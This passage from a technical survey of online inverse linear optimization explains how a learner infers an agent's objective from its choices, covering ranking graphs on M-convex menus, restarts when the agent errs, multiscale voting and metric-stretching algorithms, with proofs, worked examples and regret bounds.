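No swap can improve a best action. For the converse, suppose no swap improves x, and let y be a best action that differs from x by as few units as possible. If y is not x, the exchange property gives items i and j such that x can swap i for j and y can swap j for i. Since no swap improves x, w(i) is at least w(j), so y + e_i − e_j is worth at least as much as y. But it is also closer to x than y is, which contradicts the choice of y. So y is x, and x is best. A more general version of this test for convex functions, the M-optimality criterion, appears in *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part II* (2018).

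The test makes a choice much easier to summarize. If the physician picks 5 of the 10 people on duty, there are 252 possible teams, but checking whether the chosen team is the best one takes only 25 comparisons, each between a person on the team and a person left out. An optimal choice therefore shows 25 facts about the ranking of the staff, but not how team members rank against each other or how the people left out do.

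The test also implies that the best action depends only on the order of the entries of w*, not on their sizes. The d entries have d! possible orders, a large but finite number, whereas on general menus infinitely many objectives could each lead to different choices.

### The ranking graph

Oki and Sakaue's learner stores its comparisons in a directed graph with one point for each item. An arrow from i to j records evidence that i is worth more than j. The graph starts with no arrows, and each round runs as follows.

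1. The learner picks an estimate ŵ_t with distinct entries that agrees with every arrow, so ŵ_t(i) > ŵ_t(j) whenever there is an arrow from i to j.
2. It recommends the best action under ŵ_t.
3. It sees the agent's action x_t and draws an arrow from i to j for every swap x_t − e_i + e_j on the menu.

The paper assumes that no two entries of w* are equal. If the agent also never errs, every arrow agrees with the true order, so the arrows cannot form a cycle and a suitable estimate always exists. The learner can find one by repeatedly removing an item that no remaining arrow points to and giving it the next-highest value. This takes about d² operations.

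The proof shows that the learner can be wrong only in a round that adds an arrow. If a round adds none, then ŵ_t already agreed with every comparison that the swap test makes for x_t, so x_t is a best action under ŵ_t. It is also the only one. If there were two, exchanging some item i in one for some item j in the other would change their values by equal and opposite amounts. These amounts would not be zero because the entries of ŵ_t are distinct, so one of the two actions would improve, which is impossible for a best action. The learner must therefore have recommended x_t.

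Every wrong recommendation therefore adds a new arrow. Each pair of items gets at most one arrow, so the learner makes at most d(d − 1)/2 wrong recommendations. Oki and Sakaue assume that the regret in each round is at most a constant, so the total regret is O(d²).

A learner that fills in the unknown part of the order badly can make the maximum number of mistakes. Suppose it starts with the staff in the reverse of the true order, and each menu offers two people who are adjacent in its current order and whom it ranks wrongly. If it only swaps those two after each mistake, then with 20 people it makes 190 mistakes before its order is right.

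### Cutting through the middle of the remaining orders

To reduce the number of mistakes, the learner can choose its estimate as in the elimination method. Let P_t be the set of vectors with entries between 0 and 1 that agree with all the arrows so far. The learner uses the centroid of P_t as its estimate, with a tiny adjustment if two entries are equal. P_1 is the whole cube, which divides into d! pieces of equal volume, one for each order of the items, so a three-dimensional cube divides into six.

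Suppose the recommendation is wrong.

1. At least one new arrow, say from i to j, contradicts the estimate. Otherwise x_t would pass the swap test under ŵ_t, and the learner would have recommended it.
2. The learner removes all vectors with w(i) < w(j) from P_t. The centroid is among them, so by Grünbaum's theorem the cut removes at least 1/e of the volume.
3. No arrow contradicts the true order, so its piece always remains. The volume therefore never falls below 1/d!.

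After n wrong recommendations, (1 − 1/e)^n is thus at least 1/d!, which gives

n ≤ ln(d!) / 0.459 = O(d log d).

With 20 people, the limit falls from 190 wrong recommendations to 92. With 100 people, it falls from 4,950 to 793. For five people or fewer, counting pairs gives a limit at least as good.

On M-convex menus, the learner has nothing more to gain once only one order remains. In the general elimination method, the volume has no comparable lower limit. Padding provides one, but it also makes the bound depend on log T.

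Computing the centroid exactly is at least as hard as counting the orders that agree with a set of arrows, a problem for which no fast method is known. The learner can instead approximate the centroid with a random walk through P_t, which takes time of order d⁶ per round, ignoring logarithmic factors. If each approximation fails with probability at most 1/T², the failures add only a constant to the expected regret.

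In the September preprint *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, Kitaoka (2026) avoids the centroid and proves that the ordinary online Newton step has regret O(Ld log(2dL)) on M-convex menus, where L is the largest distance between an available action and the best one. The proof uses a stand-in objective that keeps the items in their true order but spaces their values evenly. The stand-in leads to the same choices as w*. If its entries add up to 1, every wrong action scores at least 2/(d(d − 1)) below the best one under the stand-in, while the gap under w* could be arbitrarily small. The learner doesn't need to know the stand-in, because it is used only in the proof.

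Kitaoka compares the two results in the same units and finds that the regret bounds differ only inside the logarithm. The bounds on the number of wrong recommendations differ more. They are O(Ld³ log(2dL)) for the online Newton step with entries that add up to 1 and O(d log d) for the centroid. Kitaoka's analysis covers only agents who never make mistakes.

### An experiment with 20 items

In their appendix, Oki and Sakaue compare the ranking methods with the online Newton step and gradient descent on simulated choices. In each round, 10 of 20 items are available, and the agent chooses the best 5. The table shows the total regret, averaged over five runs of 5,000 rounds each, with 95% confidence intervals. The centroid versions differ in how many random-walk steps they take to approximate the centroid.

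| Method | Total regret | Time per round |
|---|---|---|
| Any order that fits the arrows | 1.64 ± 0.34 | 11 µs |
| Centroid, 100 steps | 1.68 ± 0.26 | 23 µs |
| Centroid, 1,000 steps | 1.49 ± 0.16 | 120 µs |
| Centroid, 10,000 steps | 1.20 ± 0.38 | 1,100 µs |
| Online Newton step | 3.51 ± 0.78 | 70 µs |
| Gradient descent | 4.85 ± 1.11 | 4 µs |

All four ranking methods have less than half the average regret of the online Newton step, and the simplest is also about six times as fast. The benefit of the centroid is less clear. Its average regret falls as the approximation improves, but even with 10,000 steps its interval overlaps with that of the simplest method, which takes a hundredth of the time. This may be because each choice yields 25 comparisons and there are only 190 pairs, so random menus soon reveal most of the order. An opponent who designed the menus to exploit a badly filled-in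 order could widen the gap between the two methods. The experiment did not test how the method handles mistakes, because the agent made none.

### Why the regret must grow with d

The bound can be improved by at most a factor of log d. Oki and Sakaue adapt a construction from Sakaue and colleagues to prove that on M-convex menus every learner, even a randomized one, has worst-case regret of at least order d.

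In the construction, each menu concerns one item. The agent may take any whole number of units from −k to k, where k = √d/4 and a negative number means giving units away. An extra item absorbs the difference, which keeps the total at zero and makes the menu M-convex. Suppose the extra item is worth nothing and every other item is worth either 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability. (Tiny changes to these values keep them distinct without affecting the argument.) When an item first comes up, the learner has no information about the sign of its value, so any recommendation is worth 0 on average. The agent takes k or −k units and gains k/√d = 1/4. Once all d items have come up, the learner's expected regret is d/4.

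This does not contradict the O(√d) bound that Gupta and colleagues prove for arbitrary action sets, because that bound applies only to actions of length at most 1. The actions here have lengths of order √d, and shrinking them to length 1 reduces the regret to order √d.

The learner must learn each item's value separately because one item's value gives no information about the others. When people compare complex objects, d can be very large, and Oki and Sakaue leave open what additional structure would allow faster learning.

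### When the arrows form a cycle

Now suppose the agent can make mistakes. A wrong choice can produce a wrong arrow, and a wrong arrow can remove the true order from P_t. The learner can't see this directly, but it can check for cycles. If every choice since the record began had been optimal, an arrow from i to j would imply w*(i) > w*(j). Following the arrows around a cycle would then give w*(i) > w*(i), which is impossible. So if the learner finds a cycle, at least one of those choices was wrong, and it erases all the arrows and starts again.

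Oki and Sakaue illustrate the method with three items. Suppose Ana is worth 0.9 to the physician, Ben 0.6 and Cleo 0.2. Two of them are on duty for each operation, and the physician picks one. The resident breaks ties alphabetically.

| Round | On duty | Estimate (Ana, Ben, Cleo) | Recommended | Chosen | New arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Ben | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | Ana | Ana | Ana → Ben |
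| 2 | Ben, Cleo | 0.67, 0.33, 0.50 | Cleo | Cleo (mistake) | Cleo → Ben |
| 3 | Ana, Ben | 0.63, 0.25, 0.63 | Ana | Ana | none |
| 4 | Ben, Cleo | 0.63, 0.25, 0.63 | Cleo | Ben | Ben → Cleo |

After round 2, only two orders fit the arrows, Ana–Cleo–Ben and Cleo–Ana–Ben, and both are wrong. The error does no harm in round 3, because the choice from that menu depends only on how Ana compares with Ben. In round 4 the resident loses 0.4, and the physician's choice completes a cycle between Ben and Cleo. The resident then erases the record.

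R_obs is 0.4, all from round 4. R* is 0.8, because it also includes round 2, where the resident and the physician both chose Cleo.

A cycle can involve more than two items. Suppose the physician had correctly picked Ana over Ben, then wrongly picked Cleo over Ana. The resident would infer that Cleo is better than Ben without seeing the physician choose between them. If the physician later picked Ben over Cleo, the three arrows would form a cycle, although no two of them contradict each other directly. The resident would then know that at least one of the three choices was wrong, but not which one.

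### Why hidden errors do not spoil the bound

The argument for wrong recommendations relies only on the swap test under ŵ_t, so it doesn't require x_t to be optimal under w*. If the arrows contain no cycle and a round adds no new arrow, the learner's recommendation therefore equals the agent's choice, even if that choice is bad or earlier arrows are false. The bound follows in three steps.

1. As long as there is no cycle, at least one order fits all the arrows. It need not be the true one. P_t therefore still has a volume of at least 1/d!.
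2. Every round in which the recommendation and the choice differ removes at least 1/e of that volume, unless it closes a cycle. Between two restarts, there are at most ln(d!)/0.459 such rounds, plus the one that closes the cycle.
3. Each cycle requires at least one mistake since the last restart. Two restarts can never rely on the same mistake, so there are at most C restarts and at most C + 1 periods.

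R_obs is therefore O((C + 1) d log d). With 20 people and 5 mistakes, the recommendation differs from the choice in at most 6 × 92 + 5 = 557 rounds, however many rounds there are. The algorithm never uses C. The same bound applies to R*, up to a constant factor.

If Ben and Cleo are never on duty together again after round 2, the wrong arrow between them may stay in the graph forever without causing any loss. If the physician instead preferred Cleo to Ben every time, no cycle would reveal the mistake, and only R* and C would grow.

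The ranking method also recovers in the example where one mistake ruined the elimination method, because the two treatments, e1 and e2, form an M-convex menu. When the physician mistakenly picks e2, the learner draws an arrow from e2 to e1. It recommends e2 in the next round and loses 0.2, but the physician then chooses e1, which adds the opposite arrow. The two arrows contradict each other, so the learner restarts. If the tie-break then selects e1 again, the learner has no further losses. The elimination method never encountered such a contradiction and lost 0.2 in every later round.

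### Why no two items may be equally good

If Ana and Ben are equally good, the physician may pick Ana one day and Ben the next without making a mistake. The two choices form a cycle, so the learner restarts even though C is zero. Suppose Cleo is worse than both, and the learner's tie-break favours Cleo whenever the record is empty. After each restart, the learner recommends Cleo over Ana and incurs regret. If the physician then picks Ana and Ben once each, the pattern repeats every three rounds, and the regret grows in proportion to T.

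When the agent never errs, Oki and Sakaue can handle ties by merging the items on a cycle. Each arrow then means that one item is worth at least as much as the next, so all the items on the cycle must be equal, and confusing them does no harm. If the agent might err, a cycle could come from either a tie or a mistake. Merging Ana with Cleo after a single wrong choice would make the learner treat them as equals from then on.

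The values must be distinct but can be arbitrarily close. If Ana is worth 0.9 and Ben 0.8999, picking Ben over Ana counts as a full mistake and can trigger a restart. The guarantee is therefore weak for a physician who often confuses people of almost equal ability, although such confusions have little effect on the bounds in terms of D_T.

### What a restart throws away

In the three-person example, the record contained one wrong arrow when the resident erased the whole record. The resident also lost the correct arrow from Ana to Ben and the arrow from Ben to Cleo that had revealed the error. With a large staff, one mistake late in the process can cause the learner to erase an almost complete ranking, and the learner may have to rebuild all of it. This is why the bound multiplies d log d by C + 1 instead of adding C to it.

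The learner could instead record which choice produced each arrow and repair a cycle by deleting only the choices behind its arrows, repeating this until no cycle remains. The proof would still hold because each repair would remove at least one mistake, so there would be at most C repairs and the worst-case bound would be the same. In the example, the resident would delete rounds 2 and 4 and keep the arrow from Ana to Ben.

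The density method's bound, O(d log T + C), increases less with each mistake. With 20 items and a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the restart bound is lower for up to three mistakes and the density bound is lower for four or more. A longer horizon favours the restarts, but only slowly, because the density bound grows with log T. Oki and Sakaue leave open how the best possible regret on M-convex menus depends on C.

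## Regret that stays bounded over any number of rounds

The ranking method's bound does not grow with the number of rounds T, but it holds only for M-convex menus. For arbitrary menus, every efficient method so far has a bound that grows with T. Under such a bound, the average loss per patient tends to zero, but the total can keep growing for as long as the resident practises. A bound that does not depend on T limits the total harm across all the patients the resident will ever see. For example, if the total loss can never exceed 100, at most 1,000 recommendations can fall short by 0.1 or more, however many patients there are.

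The uniform bound of Gollapudi and colleagues covers arbitrary menus but is exponential in d. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026), a September preprint, lists later uniform bounds that rely on extra structure, including the one for M-convex menus and one that requires every action's gap to be at least a fixed multiple of its distance from the best action. No uniform bound polynomial in d was known for arbitrary menus until August 2026, when the preprint *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) gave a learner with regret O(d). A month later, Cai and colleagues matched this order with a proper learner that is far faster.

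### One vote over tests of many accuracies

Dewasurendra's learner judges actions with tests, each consisting of a candidate objective w and a tolerance ε. A test accepts an action if the action's gap would be at most ε with w as the true objective.

There are infinitely many candidates, so for each tolerance ε the learner uses a finite list of them, called a cover. Whatever w* is, some candidate on the list gives every action a gap within ε of the one w* gives it. If we scale values so that no gap exceeds 1, a list of (3/ε)^d candidates is long enough.

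With a single tolerance ε, the learner can limit the number of rounds that lose more than 2ε to d log₂(3/ε), but every other round may lose up to 2ε. The total regret is at most d log₂(3/ε) + 2εT. The best choice of ε is about d/T, which gives the d log T bound again.

Dewasurendra combines the tolerances 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on in a single vote. The tests with tolerance 2^(−j−1) share an initial weight of 2^(−j) equally, so all the weights together add up to 1. In each round, the learner

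1. recommends the action whose accepting tests have the largest total weight;
2. sees the agent's choice and deletes every test that rejects it;
3. doubles the weight of every test that accepts the choice but rejects the recommendation.

The total weight never increases. Because the recommendation won the vote, the tests that accept only the recommendation weigh at least as much as the tests that accept only the choice. Deleting the first group therefore removes at least as much weight as doubling the second group's weight adds.

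For each tolerance ε, the list contains a candidate whose gaps are within ε of the true ones. If the agent never errs, its choices have a true gap of zero, so this candidate's test accepts them all and is never eliminated. If the test also accepts the recommendation, the learner loses at most 2ε. Each loss above 2ε doubles the test's weight, which cannot exceed 1. Losses above 2^(−j) can therefore occur at most log₂(list size) + j times.

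With d = 10 attributes, the learner can lose more than half the largest possible gap in at most 36 rounds, and more than 1/1,024 of it in at most 135. Halving the threshold raises the limit by only d + 1 rounds, and the additional losses are half as large, so the losses over all thresholds sum to at most about 4.6d + 2. If w* and all actions have length at most 1, gaps can be as large as 2, and the regret is at most about 9.2d + 6 for any compact menus and any horizon.

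### How the vote handles mistakes

Deleting a test after one rejection has the same flaw as deleting candidates, because one bad choice can remove the tests that were right. For agents who err, Dewasurendra multiplies a test's weight by 1 − γ when the test rejects the choice and by 1 + γ when it rejects the recommendation, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. The tests are also more tolerant relative to the accuracy of their cover. A choice only slightly worse than the best then lowers the right tests' weight only at the finest tolerances, where each lost round matters little, while a very bad choice lowers it at almost every tolerance.

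The price of a mistake is therefore proportional to its size, and R* is at most a constant times D_T plus O(d). For γ = 1/4 the constant is about 7.7. With more closely spaced tolerances and a smaller γ, the learner can get

R* ≤ (1 + η) D_T + O(d ln(1/η)/η)

for any η that it fixes in advance between 0 and 1/2. The coin-flip example rules out a coefficient below 1, so this is close to the best possible. Subtracting D_T leaves ηD_T plus the same second term as a bound on R_obs. A learner that knew D_T, and knew it to be much larger than d, could set η = √(d/D_T) and obtain √(d D_T) up to a logarithmic factor. A learner that doesn't know D_T has no such choice available, whereas MetaGrad adapts to it automatically.

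Dewasurendra tested this version on film ratings from MovieLens 100K. For each of the ten users with the most ratings, a fitted model with two hidden attributes served as the true objective, and the learner knew everything about it except the direction of w*. Each of 256 menus held ten films, and the film the user had rated highest counted as the choice, though it was often not the best one under the model. The table gives the total loss against the best film, averaged over the ten users.

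| Who picks the film | Average total loss |
|---|---|
| The user's own ratings | 14.82 |
| A proper gradient-type learner | 7.74 |
| The multiscale vote | 3.53 |

In the notation used here, D_T is 14.82 and R* is 3.53, so R_obs is about −11.3. For all ten users, the learner did better than the choices it learned from, and for seven it also did better than the proper learner. But the experiment used the model to define what counted as a good film, so it doesn't show that users would have preferred the recommendations.

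### Why the vote is hard to use

Each user in this experiment required 4,810 tests, which is manageable because the only unknown was an angle. In general, the finest tolerance must be about 1/T, and the number of tests is T^Θ(d), meaning T to a power proportional to d. With 10 attributes and 1,000 rounds, the standard cover at the finest tolerance has about 10³⁸ candidates. Finding the winner of the vote is also a nonconvex problem, so a route planner that quickly finds the best path for given weights cannot solve it.

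The learner is also improper. In the earlier example, a test with a tolerance of three minutes accepts the bridge whether a euro is worth one minute or three. The test rejects the back road at one of these rates and the motorway at the other. If such coarse tests hold most of the weight, the learner chooses the bridge, although it is not the best route at any exchange rate.

### Turning recommendations into queries

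Cai and colleagues avoid the vote by returning to the geometric game of Gollapudi and colleagues. The hidden point w* lies in a known set, and R is the largest length of any point in that set. In each round the learner queries a point p_t, and the opponent replies with a unit vector v_t such that ⟨w* − p_t, v_t⟩ ≥ 0.

The reply is a direction v_t in which w* lies at least as far as p_t. The learner's loss, which it never observes, is ρ_t = ⟨w* − p_t, v_t⟩, the distance by which w* lies beyond p_t in that direction.

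The learner uses p_t as its estimate ŵ_t and recommends the best action under that estimate. It then sets v_t to δ_t divided by its length, skipping rounds in which the choice and the recommendation agree. If p_t is zero, as it is at the start, the learner bases its recommendation on any fixed nonzero vector instead.

With this choice of v_t, ρ_t is the distance from w* to the cutting plane in the elimination method. For actions of length at most 1, therefore,

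R_obs ≤ Σ r_t ≤ 2 Σ ρ_t.

So if the sum of the ρ_t has a bound that does not depend on T, R_obs does too. The agent's action only has to be at least as good as the recommendation, so a mediocre physician is an adequate teacher for a resident who is no better.

### A metric that stiffens faster

Like the online Newton step, the algorithm of Cai and colleagues keeps a metric H_t that makes steps short in familiar directions. It starts with p_1 = 0 and H_1 equal to the identity matrix. After each reply it computes

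s_t = √(v_tᵀH_t⁻¹v_t),

H_{t+1} = H_t + (τ/s_t) v_tv_tᵀ,

p_{t+1} = p_t + α H_{t+1}⁻¹v_t,

where α and τ are small positive constants. The number s_t is the length of the step H_t⁻¹v_t as the metric measures it. It equals 1 in a direction with no earlier replies and shrinks as replies accumulate there.

Unlike the online Newton step, this method divides by s_t. The online Newton step adds as much to the metric for the hundredth comparison in a direction as for the first. With the division, each further comparison adds more because s_t has become smaller.

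With one attribute and τ = 1, H_t is a single number h_t and s_t² is 1/h_t. Without the division, h_t increases by 1 in each round, so s_t² is 1/t. With the division, h_t increases by √h_t in each round, so √h_t increases by about 1/2 and s_t² falls roughly like 4/t². The table shows the sum of s_t² in both cases.

| Rounds | Without division by s_t | With division by s_t |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | 2.43 |
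| 1,000 | 7.49 | 2.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | 2.81 |

The regret bound has no log T term because each step in the proof contributes α²s_t², and the sum of 1/t² converges, whereas the sum of 1/t grows like ln T.

### Why the regret is at most 11dR

The proof follows the squared distance from the query to w*, measured in the current metric:

E_t² = (p_t − w*)ᵀH_t(p_t − w*).

A round changes it in three ways.

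- Moving towards v_t reduces it by 2αρ_t.
- The step has a finite length and may overshoot, which adds at most α²s_t².
- Stretching the metric along v_t makes the same distance count for more, which adds (τ/s_t)ρ_t².

The effect of the stretch looks dangerous because it divides by a number that can become tiny. But the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ρ_t ≤ E_t s_t, so the s_t cancels and the stretch adds at most τE_tρ_t. As long as τE_t ≤ α, this takes back no more than half of the progress, and

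E_{t+1}² ≤ E_t² − αρ_t + α²s_t².

Summing over the rounds gives α Σ ρ_t ≤ E_1² + α² Σ s_t². The remaining task is to bound Σ s_t² when there is more than one attribute.

Cai and colleagues use the potential tr(H_t^(−1/2)), which is the sum of 1/√λ over the d eigenvalues λ of H_t. These eigenvalues measure how far the metric has stretched in d perpendicular directions. The potential starts at d and is never negative. With one attribute, it is 1/√h_t. Since √h_t rises by about τ/2 in a round, 1/√h_t falls by about τs_t²/2. The general case takes three steps.

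1. The update subtracts a multiple of H_t⁻¹v_tv_tᵀH_t⁻¹ from H_t⁻¹, namely τ/(s_t + τs_t²) times that matrix.
2. The trace of a matrix's square root is a concave function of the matrix, so it lies below its tangents. This fact, a case of Klein's inequality, shows that the potential falls by at least τ v_tᵀH_t^(−3/2)v_t / (2(s_t + τs_t²)).
3. Because x^(3/2) is convex, v_tᵀH_t^(−3/2)v_t is at least s_t³. Both s_t and τ are at most 1, so the fall is at least τs_t²/4.

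The falls cannot add up to more than the starting value d. Therefore

Σ s_t² ≤ 4d/τ

over any number of rounds. The online Newton step's analysis uses the logarithm of the determinant of H_t instead, which can grow without limit, and its growth is of order d log T.

Cai and colleagues set τ = 1/(6d) and α = R/(2√3 d). The overshoots then add at most 2R² in total, and E_1² is at most R², so E_t never exceeds √3 R. That is exactly what the condition τE_t ≤ α requires, so the argument can proceed from round to round by induction. Dividing 3R² by α gives

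Σ ρ_t ≤ 6√3 dR ≤ 11dR.

For recommendations with R = 1, R_obs is at most 22d. Each round takes one optimization over the menu and about d² operations. The learner needs no projection, because the query stays within √3 R of w* without one. It also doesn't need to know T. Cai and colleagues disclose that Cogentic, an AI system built on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the full proof of the main result from a single prompt, and that they then verified it.

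CoRectron's bound can be lower than the uniform bound for many rounds. If actions are at most 1 apart and w* has length 1, the uniform bound is about 10.4d. CoRectron's bound, with its parameter λ set to d, exceeds this only after about 2,000d² rounds. With 10 attributes (d = 10), that is about 200,000 patients.

The bound improves when all the differences δ_t lie in a space of only a few dimensions, k, perhaps because most treatments share the same side effects. The learner doesn't need to know k in advance. It can start with a guess of k = 1, then double the guess and restart whenever the replies span that many dimensions, which keeps R_obs at or below 84k. With 100 attributes and k = 2, the bound is 168 instead of 2,200.

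### Adding false directions

Suppose some replies point away from w*, so that ρ_t is negative. Let N be the sum of |ρ_t| over these replies, which is the violation total with each violation divided by the length of its δ_t.

The bound on Σ s_t² holds for any sequence of unit vectors, true or false, so only the distance inequality changes. The stretch now adds at most α|ρ_t|, and the step itself adds 2α|ρ_t| instead of subtracting. The new inequality is

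E_{t+1}² ≤ E_t² − αρ_t + α²s_t² if ρ_t ≥ 0,

E_{t+1}² ≤ E_t² + 3α|ρ_t| + α²s_t² if ρ_t < 0.

A false reply can therefore undo the guaranteed progress of true replies three times its size. Over the whole run, false replies add at most 3αN to the squared distance. To keep E_t below √3 R despite this, the learner must take smaller steps when N is large. Cai and colleagues set α to the smaller of R/(4√3 d) and R²/(3N), and τ to α/(√3 R). The positive ρ_t then sum to at most

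14dR + 6N.

For recommendations with R = 1, this gives R_obs ≤ 28d + 12N. Since C mistakes add at most √3 C to N, R_obs is at most 28d + 21C. Each mistake has a gap of at most 2, so R* is at most 28d + 23C. Neither bound depends on T, unlike the density method's O(d log T + C).

In the example where the elimination method failed, the physician mistakenly picks e2 once and then always picks e1. The mistake moves the estimate towards e2. The next choice moves it almost all the way back, but the step is shorter because the metric has stretched. The resident therefore recommends e2 twice before returning to e1, and loses 0.4 in total.

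### How an opponent can strand the query

The value of α in the theorem depends on N, so the learner needs an upper bound on N before it starts. It can tolerate some errors without this bound by halving the values of α and τ it would use if there were no errors. The guarantee then covers any N up to about 2.3dR, which is enough for the worst possible reply in 4d/3 rounds. But no fixed choice of α and τ covers every N.

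The same finite sum that removed log T explains this. In round t, the query moves by at most αs_t² along v_t, and these moves add up to at most 4dα/τ, even over infinitely many rounds. If an opponent's false replies use up enough of this total movement, the query can end up too far from w* ever to return. The learner then keeps incurring loss even if the opponent answers every later query honestly.

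A case with one attribute shows that this requires little. Let w* = 1 and R = 1, and let the learner use the error-free values α = 0.289 and τ = 1/6.

1. The query starts at 0. The opponent falsely replies −1 in the first 13 rounds, which moves the query to −1.73. The violation total is then about 26.
2. From then on, the opponent truthfully replies +1. But the remaining steps, however many there are, add up to only 1.67.
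3. The query never gets above −0.05, so the learner loses more than 1 in every later round.

If the learner had known that N could reach 26, it would have set α to about 0.013. The false replies would then have moved the query by less than 0.17, leaving ample travel to return. Cai and colleagues argue that no schedule of step sizes can remove the limit on travel, and they leave open how to reach O(dR + N) without knowing N. Gupta and colleagues report a solution that lets the metric shrink again.

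### Why a menu protects the learner

The example relies on replies that no choice from a menu can produce. Suppose the menu contains the actions −1 and 1. Once the estimate is negative, the learner recommends −1. If the agent again mistakenly chooses −1, the choice matches the recommendation and the estimate does not change. More generally, ⟨ŵ_t, v_t⟩ is never positive for a proper learner, so the agent's choices cannot keep pushing the estimate in the direction it already points.

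With this, we don't need an upper bound on the errors, provided we measure them by the agent's deficits. Set R = 1 and τ = 1/(36d). Let A be the sum of the positive ⟨w*, v_t⟩ and F the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. Each of these absolute values is the agent's deficit in round t divided by the length of δ_t. An argument similar to CoRectron's then bounds A.

1. Since ⟨ŵ_t, v_t⟩ ≤ 0, the squared length of the estimate in the metric grows by at most α²s_t² per round. The length therefore never exceeds 2α√(d/τ) = 12dα, whatever the agent does.
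2. The vector H_tŵ_t is a sum of the earlier replies, each multiplied by a number between 2α/3 and α. Its inner product with w* is therefore at least α(2A/3 − F).
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the same inner product is at most 12dα times the length of w* in the metric. That length is at most 1 + (A + F)/(72d).

Combining the two estimates gives A ≤ 24d + 7F/3. Each mistake adds at most 1 to F, so R_obs is at most 48d + 5C, and the learner doesn't need C as an input. The bound does not depend on the step size α because α changes only the length of the estimate, not the recommendations. The argument does not answer the question Cai and colleagues leave open, because in the query game a false reply may point in any direction. F can also be much larger than N when the estimate is badly wrong.

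## Revoking old evidence when the estimate moves away

Cai and colleagues' metric never shrinks, so each comparison shortens all later steps in its direction, even after the query has moved far from where the learner made the comparison. To keep the query mobile, the algorithm must stretch the metric very gradually, which makes the regret grow with d instead of √d. Even then, an opponent who gives enough false replies can leave the query stuck. Gupta and colleagues avoid both problems by revoking a stretch once the query has moved away from where the stretch was made.

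A construction like the one for M-convex menus shows that no learner can do better than √d. If the i-th menu contains only e_i and −e_i, and the weight of attribute i is 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, the expected loss is 1/√d per round, or √d over d rounds.

Sakaue's matrix-weights method of September 2026 reached O(√d) first, but it is randomized and improper, has no polynomial bound on its running time, and assumes the agent never errs. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm is deterministic and proper, and it runs in polynomial time.

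### A stretch and its slab

The learner again queries a point p_t and receives a unit vector v_t. If the reply is correct, w* lies at least as far along v_t as p_t does. Each round has three parts.

1. The query moves in the direction H⁻¹v_t for a time α, where H is the current metric.
2. Each earlier stretch has a slab, the region between two parallel planes. If the query reaches the edge of a slab, the learner revokes that stretch by subtracting its term from H. The query then continues in the direction that the new metric gives.
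3. At the end of the move, the learner adds a new stretch γ_t v_tv_tᵀ to the metric. The slab of this stretch contains all points within 4αs_t² of p_{t+1}, measured along v_t.

As before, s_t² = v_tᵀH⁻¹v_t, now computed with the metric that remains at the end of the move. The weight γ_t is 1/(8s_t²), so the weight times the half-width of the slab is always α/2. A stretch with a larger weight therefore has a narrower slab and expires sooner.

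The slabs are not knowledge sets. They exclude no candidates, and w* can lie inside or outside any of them.

### One move in the plane

Suppose α = 1 and two stretches are active. One acts along the horizontal axis and has weight 2, so its slab has a half-width of 1/4. The other acts along the vertical axis and has weight 1, so its slab has a half-width of 1/2. The metric is then the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2.

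Suppose the query starts at (0, 0), the right edge of the horizontal stretch's slab is 0.1 away, and the upper edge of the vertical stretch's slab is 0.3 away. The reply is v_t = (0.6, 0.8).

| Time | Active stretches | Velocity | Query at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | both | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.2) |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | vertical | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.25, 0.3) |
| 0.75 to 1 | neither | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.5) |

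At time 0.5 the query reaches the edge of the horizontal stretch's slab, so the learner revokes this stretch and the horizontal speed triples. At time 0.75 the same happens to the vertical stretch, and the query moves straight along v_t for the rest of the round. A single step with the original metric would have ended at (0.2, 0.4).

The metric is now the identity, so s_t is 1. The new stretch has weight 1/8, and its slab has a half-width of 4.

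### Why heavy stretches have to expire

The new stretches are much heavier than those of Cai and colleagues. With 100 attributes and s_t = 1, their algorithm adds a stretch of weight 1/600, compared with 1/8 for the new one.

If such heavy stretches were permanent, the query could stall even with an honest opponent. Suppose w* lies at distance R from the origin along the first axis, and every reply points towards it. Each stretch would multiply the metric in this direction by 9/8, so each step would be 8/9 as long as the one before, and the steps would total at most 9α. Gupta and colleagues set α = R/(3√d), so with 100 attributes the query would move at most 0.3R, and the learner would lose at least 0.7R in every round.

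With revocation, the query keeps leaving old slabs as it advances. A stretch then lasts about four rounds, the metric settles near 2 in this direction, and each round moves the query by about α/2. With 100 attributes, the query reaches w* after about 60 rounds.

### How a revoked stretch refunds its cost

The proof again follows the squared distance from the query to w* in the current metric. Let a be the distance from p_{t+1} to w* along v_t. Adding the stretch at p_{t+1} increases the squared distance by γ_t a². If the query has moved by Δ along v_t when the learner revokes the stretch, the revocation reduces the squared distance by γ_t(a − Δ)². The net cost is

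γ_t a² − γ_t(a − Δ)² = 2γ_tΔa − γ_tΔ².

The a² terms cancel. In the earlier algorithm, the corresponding term is quadratic in the loss and never cancels, which is why that algorithm's stretches must be so light.

As before, ρ_t is the learner's loss in the query game. Since |Δ| = 4αs_t² on the edge of the slab, one revoked stretch makes the following contributions.

- The move before the stretch reduces the squared distance by 2αρ_t but can overshoot, which adds at most α²s_t².
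- The term 2γ_tΔa adds at most αρ_t + α²s_t². The second part appears because a is smaller than ρ_t by the distance the query moved in round t, which is at most αs_t².
- The term −γ_tΔ² subtracts 2α²s_t².

Together these reduce the squared distance by at least αρ_t, and nothing remains of the overshoot.

A stretch that the learner never revokes may leave a loss of up to (9/8)α²s_t². To bound the total, Gupta and colleagues build a metric H̄ from only these surviving stretches, so H̄ can only grow. The trace of H̄⁻¹ starts at d and never becomes negative. With one attribute and no other stretches active, a surviving stretch multiplies the metric by 9/8, so its inverse falls by a ninth, which is s_t²/9. In general, each surviving stretch lowers the trace by at least s_t²/9, so the sum of s_t² over all of them is at most 9d.

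Adding everything up gives

α Σ ρ_t ≤ R² + (81/8) dα².

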